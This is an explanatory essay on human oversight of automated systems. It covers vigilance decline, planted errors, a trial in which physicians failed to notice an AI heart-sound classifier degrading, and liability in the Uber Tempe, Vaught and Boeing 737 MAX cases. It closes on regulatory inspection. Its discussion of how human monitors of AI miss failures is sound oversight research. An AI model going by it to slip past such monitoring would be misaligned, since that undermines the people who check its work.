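This doesn't mean the software makes care worse overall. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. A loss of unaided skill matters mainly when the software is unavailable or wrong, so a hospital needs to know how often that happens.

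### Practising by hand

The obvious remedy for fading skill is practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, if that is impossible, giving them a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but fast reactions require a realistic one. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of responses to particular faults.

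Casner's results suggest that much of pilots' practice goes to the skills that last longest rather than the ones that fade. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot, but they usually kept the flight director's guidance cues. Only two sometimes flew without those cues, and none ever practised navigating without the computer.

Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better in the simulator than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may repeat a few familiar failures. A pilot who knows that the session includes a blocked speed probe can rehearse the response without having to work out what is wrong.

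### Breaks and better signals

Practice does little for a supervisor whose attention has faded, but Mackworth found that rest helps more. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in attention. Telling people how well they are doing also helps, but urging them to pay attention does not, so a memo about vigilance is one of the least effective responses to a missed alarm.

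Designers can also make failures easier to notice. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people generally detect rare signals better by ear than by eye, and better still when a sound and a light occur together. Signals are also easier to catch when they last longer, up to about four seconds.

A display can show target values beside the actual ones, so that the operator needn't remember the targets. But Bainbridge pointed out that the operator will stop looking at the display if the computer hardly ever fails, and that a computer that can calculate the right values could compare them with the readings itself. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a leak hides it until the leak is too serious to compensate for, so she asked that the controller also monitor for unusual changes.

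She argued that if people are to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer must work by a method and at a speed they can follow, even if another method would work better. Few designers will accept that restriction when the better method is the reason for using a computer.

### Planting errors

Another way to keep people alert is to give them more errors to find. Airport X-ray software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and then reveals that it was a test.

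Suppose the organisation in the earlier example adds 40 planted errors to the 1,000 outputs. If the reviewer still catches half of all errors, she catches 25 and wrongly rejects about 50 good outputs, so 1 in 3 of her rejections is right instead of 1 in 11. The organisation can also now estimate the share of errors she catches. She caught 20 of the 40 planted errors, so her true rate is probably between a third and two thirds.

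Laboratory evidence gives some support for planting errors. People detect a larger share of signals when signals are common, and several studies found that people who started with frequent signals kept an advantage after the signals became rare. But in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment, false alarms rose along with detections, so planted errors may also lead a reviewer to reject more good work.

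Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Planted errors need not reduce trust if the reviewer learns immediately which ones were tests and can see the machine's real record separately.

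Planting fake errors has practical limits too. A screener can miss a fake weapon in an X-ray image without harming anyone, but a fake error in a prescription must never reach the patient. The tests also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A reviewer who has learned to spot misplaced decimal points may still miss a plausible dose of the wrong drug.

### Asking a second person

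Two reviewers who each independently catch half of the errors will together catch three quarters of them on average. They will also wrongly reject nearly twice as many good outputs as one reviewer, about 97 in the example. The gain depends on the reviewers' independence, so Bridges's warning about colleagues who trust each other applies.

Adding a second person may not help if both people rely on the same machine. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had not reported, and just as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. In the mammogram experiment, the second readers seemed more willing to overrule an AI than a colleague. They examined the images themselves, which is probably a more useful arrangement. A second check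 helps most when the checker has separate evidence and doesn't yet know the answer being checked.

### Judging before the machine does

The same idea can work with one person. A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's cannot simply adopt its answer and has to notice any disagreement. Researchers call this cognitive forcing.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised test of whether physicians notice when an AI gets worse, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 6 of the 48 said without being asked that the AI had deteriorated, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

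In the final stage, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, this does not establish that judging first does harm, but it gives no support for using it alone as a safeguard. One possible explanation is that a doctor who is unsure of what she heard will still defer to the AI when its answer differs from hers, even if she has written hers down.

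In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, the physicians overruled it more than half the time, so they were not simply obeying it. But few of them recognised that their individual disagreements with the AI reflected a general failure. The experiment was somewhat artificial, since it tested a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and medical software seldom goes from 90% right to always wrong in one sitting. A slower decline might be harder to notice, though, because each day would look much like the one before.

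The researchers suggest that organisations should look for patterns across many decisions. If an AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, a doctor who sees ten cases a day can expect two errors instead of one, which she could easily put down to chance even if she caught both. A hospital that later confirms the diagnosis in 1,000 cases would find about 200 errors where it expected 100. Neely would also plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must hand the decision to a person. Handing over the decision helps only if the person can make it without the machine.

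## Who is held responsible when supervision fails?

The physicians who did not notice the AI was failing in the heart-sound experiment harmed nobody. In a hospital, a physician who made the same mistake might have to explain a death to the patient's family, defend a lawsuit or answer to a licensing board. The hospital and the manufacturer might also be held responsible, and responsibility does not always fall on whoever could most easily have prevented the harm.

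"Responsible" can mean at least four things. Suppose a reactor's temperature is climbing, and company rules allow only the shift manager to shut it down.

- **Authority to act** is the right to make a decision. The manager has it for the shutdown.
- **A duty to act** is an obligation to do something. The operator must watch the temperature and call the manager.
- **Legal liability** means having to pay compensation or face punishment. If the reactor explodes, the company will probably pay the injured, and prosecutors might charge the company, the manager or the operator.
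- **A duty to explain** means having to account for what happened to victims, a regulator or the public. It may fall to directors who were nowhere near the plant.

In *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Eding Yi, an academic who writes about air taxis, calls the last of these "answerability" and includes in it the ability to put things right. Yi warns that a person can be formally responsible for an outcome without having the time, information or technical means to control it.

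### Captain, airline and manufacturer

A captain has final authority over the flight, and the FAA can suspend or revoke her licence if she breaks its rules. But passengers injured by her mistake normally seek compensation from the airline, because under vicarious liability an employer pays for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work.

Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which covers most international flights, an airline must pay for proven losses up to a little over $200,000 if a passenger dies or is injured in an accident, even if the airline did nothing wrong. It must also pay for losses above that amount unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault. Families therefore don't have to establish whether the captain or the software was at fault before they are paid. The airline can try to recover the money from the manufacturer,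 and families can also sue the manufacturer directly over a defective design or a missing warning.

### Doctor, hospital and device maker

Hospitals are vicariously liable for the nurses and residents they employ. But many American doctors are independent contractors, and a hospital may argue that such a doctor must pay for her own mistakes. That argument can fail if the hospital led the patient to believe that the doctor was its employee.

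Under the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which takes its name from a 1949 Pennsylvania case, a surgeon could be liable for a nurse's mistake in the operating theatre even though the hospital employed the nurse. This helped patients at a time when charitable hospitals were often immune from lawsuits. Most of that immunity has since gone, and surgeons work beside anaesthesiologists and other specialists whom they don't direct. Many courts have therefore abandoned the doctrine and now ask who employed or controlled the person who made the mistake.

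Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who weighs the risks for each patient and tells the patient what matters. The rule doesn't excuse an inadequate warning. It works well for a pump that can hide internal bleeding, because a doctor who knows about this risk can have nurses watch the dose. It works less well for opaque software, because a doctor may be unable to recognise its individual mistakes.

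American device makers have another defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most demanding route blocks many state-law claims about a device's design and labelling. A patient injured by such a device may be able to sue only the doctor and the hospital.

### The company that runs the plant

In industrial plants, the organisation that runs the site has the main duty. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Workers must take reasonable care too, and courts can convict directors whose neglect contributed to an offence.

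After the Buncefield explosion, prosecutors charged five companies, including the designer and the installer of a switch meant to stop the tank overfilling. The oil company Total received the largest fine, £3.6 million. None of the control room staff stood trial. Putting the duty on the company makes practical sense because the company decides how many people are on shift, how many alarms they get and whether anyone repairs a faulty gauge.

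### The moral crumple zone

The public often blames the person closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator for a system she barely controlled. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Yet the operators had acted on misleading instruments, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that blocked on the morning of the accident.

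Air France 447 is another example. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over when it can't continue. Under that rule, if the handover itself causes an accident, the autopilot hasn't failed and only the pilots are left to blame. News reports concentrated on the Air France pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised that the speed probes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

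Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 overdoses, which reporters blamed on the computer rather than on the operators who pressed the key. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The operators also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients said they were in pain.

The article covers how people perceive blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. It also does not measure how much blame an operator deserves. The Air France pilots, for example, had working controls. Judging a particular case requires asking what the operator could have done with the information, time and training she had, and who else could have prevented the accident more easily.

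### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against Vasquez were possible.

The accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds:

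| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg but does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The driver begins to steer |

Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake. If preventing a crash required harder braking, the software left the emergency to the driver.

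The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because the systems' radars used the same frequencies. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph before it hit the pedestrian in the other three.

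The driver, Vasquez, had plenty of time to prevent the crash. The car was about 107 metres (350 feet) away when it first detected Herzberg. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop in roughly 60 metres. NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard. But Vasquez had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

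The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber could review video of its drivers but seldom did, and it had cut the crew of each car from two to one a few months before the crash.

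The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years' supervised probation.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, sees the case as a plain example of a crumple zone and attributes the distraction of the driver, Vasquez, to attention fading during passive monitoring. The timing doesn't fit that explanation well, because Vasquez put a phone in the car's console before the trip began and was glancing towards it before she reached a public road. Complacency is more plausible, since she had supervised the same route 73 times. She also had far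 more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a brake pedal and a clear view.

Still, Uber could have prevented the death in more ways than the driver could. Afterwards it made three changes that punishing her would not have brought about. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and let the software brake hard in emergencies. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

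### RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville prescribed a sedative, Versed, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old who was anxious about a scan. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to an automated medication cabinet, which normally releases only drugs that a pharmacist has approved for that patient. She typed "VE" and found no Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which lets nurses take a drug without waiting for approval, and took the first match for the same two letters. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and Murphey died.

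Vaught missed several clear warnings. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix, and its cap carried a warning that it was a paralysing agent. She also left Murphey without watching for a reaction. She admitted the mistake as soon as she learned of it.

Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses at the hospital used the override every day, partly because of problems with a new computer system. A hospital witness testified that those problems had ended weeks earlier. Either way, an interlock that staff routinely bypass gives little protection, and only the hospital could change how often they needed to bypass it. A cabinet that required the first five letters of a drug's name would not have listed vecuronium for someone typing "VERSE".

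Vaught lost her job and later her licence. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The hospital settled with the family. It had not told the medical examiner about the vecuronium or reported the error to regulators as the rules required. Regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip, and the hospital then had to submit a plan of correction to keep its Medicare funding. Prosecutors charged only the nurse, though the state's lead investigator testified at the trial that the hospital bore a heavy share of the responsibility.

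Vaught could have read the label on the drug she was holding, so in that respect she fits Elish's definition poorly. She fits it better when one considers who had to explain the error. Her honest account became evidence against her, while the hospital said very little and faced no charges. Nurses across the country protested that colleagues would now hide their mistakes.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX

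The pilots died in the 737 MAX crashes, and in January 2021 the US Justice Department charged the manufacturer, Boeing, with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the FAA about MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a case while the company meets certain conditions.

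The Justice Department's timeline of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, shows how long it took to resolve. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but the judge rejected the terms in December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and in November the judge dismissed the charge. The deal required about $1.1 billion from Boeing in fines, compensation and spending on compliance. According to Fortune (2025), the department thought that seeking a conviction from a jury would be risky and that the deal ensured "meaningful accountability".

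Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because the agreement no longer bound anyone, that the department had consulted them adequately about the new agreement, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), their lawyer complained that the same court had rejected their challenge in 2023 for coming too early. In *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, Curley (2026) reported in May that the court had also refused to rehear the case.

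The Fifth Circuit wrote that "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS caused the crashes. This attributes the immediate failure to the pilots, even though the criminal charge was about Boeing concealing those changes. The explanation is also incomplete, because by the time of the second crash the FAA had ordered that the flight manual describe the symptoms.

In 2021 Boeing accepted civil liability for the Ethiopian Airlines crash, so the later trials were only about how much it should pay. It settled the vast majority of claims on undisclosed terms. BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026) reports that juries awarded $49.5 million to one family in May 2026 and $29 million to Naoise Connolly Ryan in August. Ryan's lawyer said she wanted accountability from a jury instead of money directly from Boeing. Her case was the third of its kind to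 go before an Illinois jury, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*.

Individuals at Boeing largely escaped punishment. Prosecutors charged one, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A Delaware court also dismissed a shareholder suit against directors and officers over the safety problems that led to a door panel blowing out of a 737 MAX in 2024, as Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports.

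The driver in Tempe and the nurse in Nashville were convicted, but Boeing was not, despite 346 deaths. The charges differed, since prosecutors accused the women of endangering or neglecting a particular person and Boeing of deceiving a regulator. Boeing also paid sums that no individual could, but a large company can treat even a billion dollars as a business expense. The families never got a criminal trial, at which Boeing would have had to answer the evidence in public.

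### Why keep a named person responsible?

There are good reasons to keep holding a named person responsible. People take more care when they will have to answer for the result. In an emergency, a crew needs to know at once which person decides. Victims also want someone to face them and say what happened, and they may not get that if every participant can blame another.

These reasons apply only as far as the named person can affect the outcome. The threat of prison may keep a driver off her phone, but it can't put a second operator in the car or make the software brake. It may even weaken the company's incentive to provide these safeguards, because if the driver takes the blame for a crash, the company loses less and still keeps the money it saved on the second operator.

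The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations hold that "accountability and authority must align" (de Vos, 2026, *AI Must Support, Not Replace*). In their view, pilots who answer for a flight must understand the systems they use and be able to control them. The associations want AI to offer options instead of giving orders, and pilots to be able to override it at all times.

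The principle that responsibility should match authority is sound, but it doesn't settle how much authority pilots should have. Taking both away from the pilot would also satisfy it, and an aircraft without a pilot would require that. A right to override at all times is harder to defend than the principle itself. Operators at Three Mile Island overrode emergency pumps that were working correctly, and the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen went against the collision-avoidance system's instruction. The pilots' associations also represent people whose jobs depend on the answer. But where a regulator limits the pilot's power to intervene, it should be hard to justify holding her liable for what the machine did while those limits applied.

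### Can a duty to supervise make negligence unavoidable?

Htin takes the problem into the law of negligence. American courts sometimes use a test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if she omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second operator costs a company $50,000 per car each year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000, which is more than the operator costs, so a company that leaves her out is negligent under the formula.

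The test is harder to apply to the person supervising. If a hospital uses an AI because it can detect tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify its answer by eye, however hard they try. Htin says that B then approaches infinity, so the doctor would not be negligent. But Htin also argues that when a law requires human oversight that people can't reliably perform, failing because of ordinary human limits might automatically be a breach of duty.

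Which of these two opposing conclusions a court reaches may depend on how the law words the duty. A doctor who only has to take reasonable care can argue that nobody could have caught the error. That defence is weaker under a law that requires effective oversight, because the missed error is itself evidence that the oversight was ineffective. Individuals face less risk where such a law puts the duty on companies, as the EU's AI Act mainly does, although an employer can still discipline the employee it assigned to the oversight.

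Htin would place more of the burden on organisations. A company that uses AI would be negligent if it gave someone a supervising role without both designing the job to suit human abilities and training that person to handle the system's failures. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. The company and the developer would both have to monitor the system in use and report serious failures.

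That would have put useful pressure on Uber, which had done little about complacency. The weak point is the developer's defence, because a developer could follow a risk-management standard and have extensive documentation for a system that no one can supervise in practice. A court would learn more from tests in which ordinary users tried to catch the system's errors, much as the chemical plants timed their operators' responses to alarms.

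## How are operators and their organisations themselves checked?

A court usually examines an organisation only after someone has been hurt. Examiners, investigators and inspectors try to find its weaknesses earlier. They can compare one crew with hundreds of others, or a new fault with ten years of maintenance records, which an operator on shift has no time or means to do. Because their role is oversight, they can't intervene directly by closing a valve or raising an aircraft's nose.

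### Testing the person

To command an airliner, a pilot needs both a licence and a type rating, a qualification for one type of aircraft, and she must keep passing tests in that type. Check pilots give these tests. FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes them as experienced pilots whom the FAA approves to judge whether others still meet the standard. Under the rule reprinted in LegalFix's *Section 121.441*, a captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months, and every six months she must also pass a check or complete an approved simulator course. To pass their checks, commuter and charter pilots must each be "the obvious master of the aircraft", according to the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

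Reactor operators have even narrower licences. According to eCFR's *Licenses*, a US licence covers a single plant and lasts six years. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in a quarter must spend 40 hours working under a colleague's direction before taking the controls again. Operators take an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. Every year, usually on a simulator, those in the standard training programme also practise responding to a loss of coolant, which the Three Mile Island crew failed to recognise.

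Doctors face looser tests. An American doctor needs a state licence. Certification by a specialty board is formally voluntary, but many hospitals require it. Most boards used to set an examination every six to ten years. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Rottman, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) describes how all 24 boards are moving to frequent open-book questions with immediate feedback. Radiologists, for example, are offered two questions a week and must answer 52 a year, according to the American College of Radiology's *Review of certification processes in other specialties and professions*.

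| | Airline captain | Reactor operator | US specialist doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the qualification covers | One type of aircraft | One plant | A whole specialty |
| Main repeat test | Flying, often in a simulator | Operating test and written examination | Mostly multiple-choice questions |
| How often | Every 6 to 12 months | Every year, with the written part every two | From weekly questions to an examination every ten years |

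The questions test what a doctor knows, but nobody watches her handle a sudden haemorrhage the way a check pilot watches a captain handle an engine fire. This is partly because aircraft of one type behave alike, so one simulator can serve thousands of pilots, while patients vary far more.

Many doctors think even the present tests are too demanding. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* reports that petitions against the internal medicine board's 2014 requirements gathered more than 22,000 signatures. Objectors complained about the time involved and the thin evidence of benefit. The second complaint has merit, since Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, found no strong support for the assumption that certified or recertified internists have better patient outcomes. But leaving doctors to judge what they need to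 study is a poor alternative because, according to Rottman and colleagues, the weakest performers overestimate their knowledge.

### Investigating without blame

After an aircraft crash, police and prosecutors may investigate whether to charge anyone while accident investigators carry out a separate inquiry. The accident investigators work under Annex 13 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which makes preventing further accidents their only purpose and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Blame is excluded because a mechanic who expects his statement to be used against him will say as little as he can. US law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

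Investigators can also put together information that nobody had at the time. After Überlingen, they could compare the TCAS instructions to both crews with the controller's, second by second. Because the NTSB is separate from the FAA, it can also criticise the regulator, as it did over Boeing's assumptions about pilots. However, it can only recommend changes for others to make.

The NTSB does not formally assign blame, but it does name a "probable cause". When that cause is a driver's inattention, as in Tempe, most people will read it as blame.

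### Reporting the near miss

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early towards Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

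The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to run it because pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences.

Suppose the first officer who dialled in 10,000 feet instead of 11,000 doesn't notice until the aircraft has gone below its cleared height. She can describe the mistake to NASA, which removes her name from the report and returns the strip that identifies her, stamped as a receipt. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as radar, it may still record it. But under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

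- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years; and
- she sent the report within 10 days.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

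AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA saw the 2023 surge in reports as a sign of a healthy safety culture. That may be right, but the count alone can't establish it, because reports also increase when there are more flights or more hazards. Reports are useful for discovering that a hazard exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is.

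A pilot can report only what she noticed, so many airlines also use software to search data from ordinary flights for events such as an approach flown too fast. FAA (2007) lists this monitoring, known as Flight Operational Quality Assurance, among its voluntary safety programmes. The data might show that crews of one airline regularly arrive too fast at one airport, which no single crew could know. The data won't show why, so the airline still has to ask the pilots.

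### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

People will report their mistakes only if they trust how the organisation will respond. "Just culture" is the usual name for a policy of punishing recklessness but not honest errors. The first officer who turned the knob too far made an honest error, whereas a pilot who flies drunk is reckless.

Many violations fall between the two. Nurses who override a medication cabinet every day do so on purpose, but they may be coping with a system that doesn't work. For such cases, the psychologist James Reason popularised the test of asking whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing one person will change little.

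The FAA's immunity covers only inadvertent violations. A pilot who reports knowingly taking a shortcut can still be fined or suspended, even if most of her colleagues take it too, yet safety departments badly need to hear about routine shortcuts. An employer's promise of just culture also doesn't bind a prosecutor, as nurses pointed out after the Vaught trial.

### Why hospitals learn less from reports

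Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation, with disappointing results. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had captured the cases of harm that its own reviewers found among Medicare patients. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, its July 2025 report, found that incident reports and other hospital systems had missed about half of them. Of 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals had investigated 17, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

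Staff may not recognise what they should report. An aircraft 1,000 feet below its cleared height is plainly in the wrong place, but a patient who deteriorates after surgery may be suffering from the disease, the operation or a mistake. The inspector general found that staff often did not regard the events as harm. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, cites a study in which the voluntary reporting system contained only 15% of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts.

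Doctors also see little come of their reports. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* surveyed 39 surgeons and trainees and found that a lack of timely feedback and visible action was among the main obstacles to reporting. The sample was small and only 34% of those approached replied, but the complaint fits the low rate of investigation. Airlines already had trained investigators when confidential reporting began, so a report could lead to an inquiry. Many hospitals acquired the forms and databases without enough people to follow up the reports.

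### Making the organisation explain itself

When a hundred flights approach the same airport too fast, the airline has a problem that goes beyond one pilot's error. Since 2018 the FAA has required airlines to have a safety management system, a set procedure for finding hazards, reducing the risks and checking that the remedy worked. In this example, the airline would find the pattern in its flight data, perhaps change the arrival procedure, and check the data again some months later. A named executive is accountable for the system, so problems that need money to fix should reach someone who can approve the spending.

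In Britain, companies that run the most hazardous sites must argue in writing, with evidence, that they have identified the major hazards and controlled them adequately. A public inquiry recommended such a document, called a safety case, for each offshore installation after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company submits the safety case to the regulator, which can refuse to accept it. Large chemical sites on land must submit a similar safety report.

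For the reactor in the earlier examples, the company might argue that an operator will respond to a high-temperature alarm and that a separate system will shut the reactor down if she doesn't. A reviewer could ask for her timed test results and for proof that the alarm and the controller don't share a thermometer. If they did share one, she might never discover it on shift.

A company may write a safety case to satisfy the regulator and learn nothing from it. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Those preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe, and they wrote the case to document that conclusion. The finished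 case then gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards, when a good one could have prevented the accident.

### An inspector at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, so it doesn't rely only on what the company writes down. The inspectors visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch repairs and tests, and ask employees about safety concerns. An operator may see a pump fail once, while an inspector can find that it has failed on three different shifts and that none of the repairs fixed the cause.

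An inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to see the plant as they do. The NRC therefore limits postings to seven years and discourages inspectors from socialising with plant employees.

In March 2026 the NRC voted to reduce this oversight. Together with earlier and proposed changes, the decision cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Both resident inspectors stay, but the NRC dropped five of their inspection procedures and moved the most important parts into other procedures. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the five had found few problems. The NRC also kept its team inspection of how plants find and correct their own faults, but cut the team from four people to two, according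 to Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes*. Plant owners will take over the security drills by 2028, with the NRC observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The NRC argues that plants have performed better since 2000 and that inspectors should focus on where the risks are. That aim is reasonable, but when an inspection finds few problems, it may be unnecessary, or plants may have avoided problems because they expected it. The NRC could learn more by first cutting an inspection procedure at some plants and comparing them with the others. A letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September questioned whether the agency had adequately assessed how its many reforms would together affect safety and independent oversight.

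### When the regulator needs the company's experts

Regulators rarely know a machine as well as the people who built or run it. Under eCFR's *Implementation*, nuclear plants may write, supervise and grade the written licence examinations for their own operators, using the NRC's criteria. The FAA delegates more, authorising some aircraft manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf that a design meets its rules. Boeing pays those on its staff, who may have to tell their own managers that an aircraft is not ready.

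After the 737 MAX crashes, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also reported signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its own employees who were doing the FAA's work. As a result, there was no strong outside check on Boeing's assumptions about the pilots.

The FAA lets companies with delegated authority disclose their own apparent breaches through a programme described in its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016). The programme helps only with breaches that a company recognises and is willing to admit.

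A serious argument for delegation is that the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to check every part of every design, and those it hired would lose touch with new technology. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and worth keeping. Congress kept it, but in December 2020 barred the FAA from delegating certain safety findings until the agency itself had reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. This limit seems right, because an outsider may be better at questioning whether pilots will respond in time than at checking the strength of a wing.

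### Do these checks prevent accidents?

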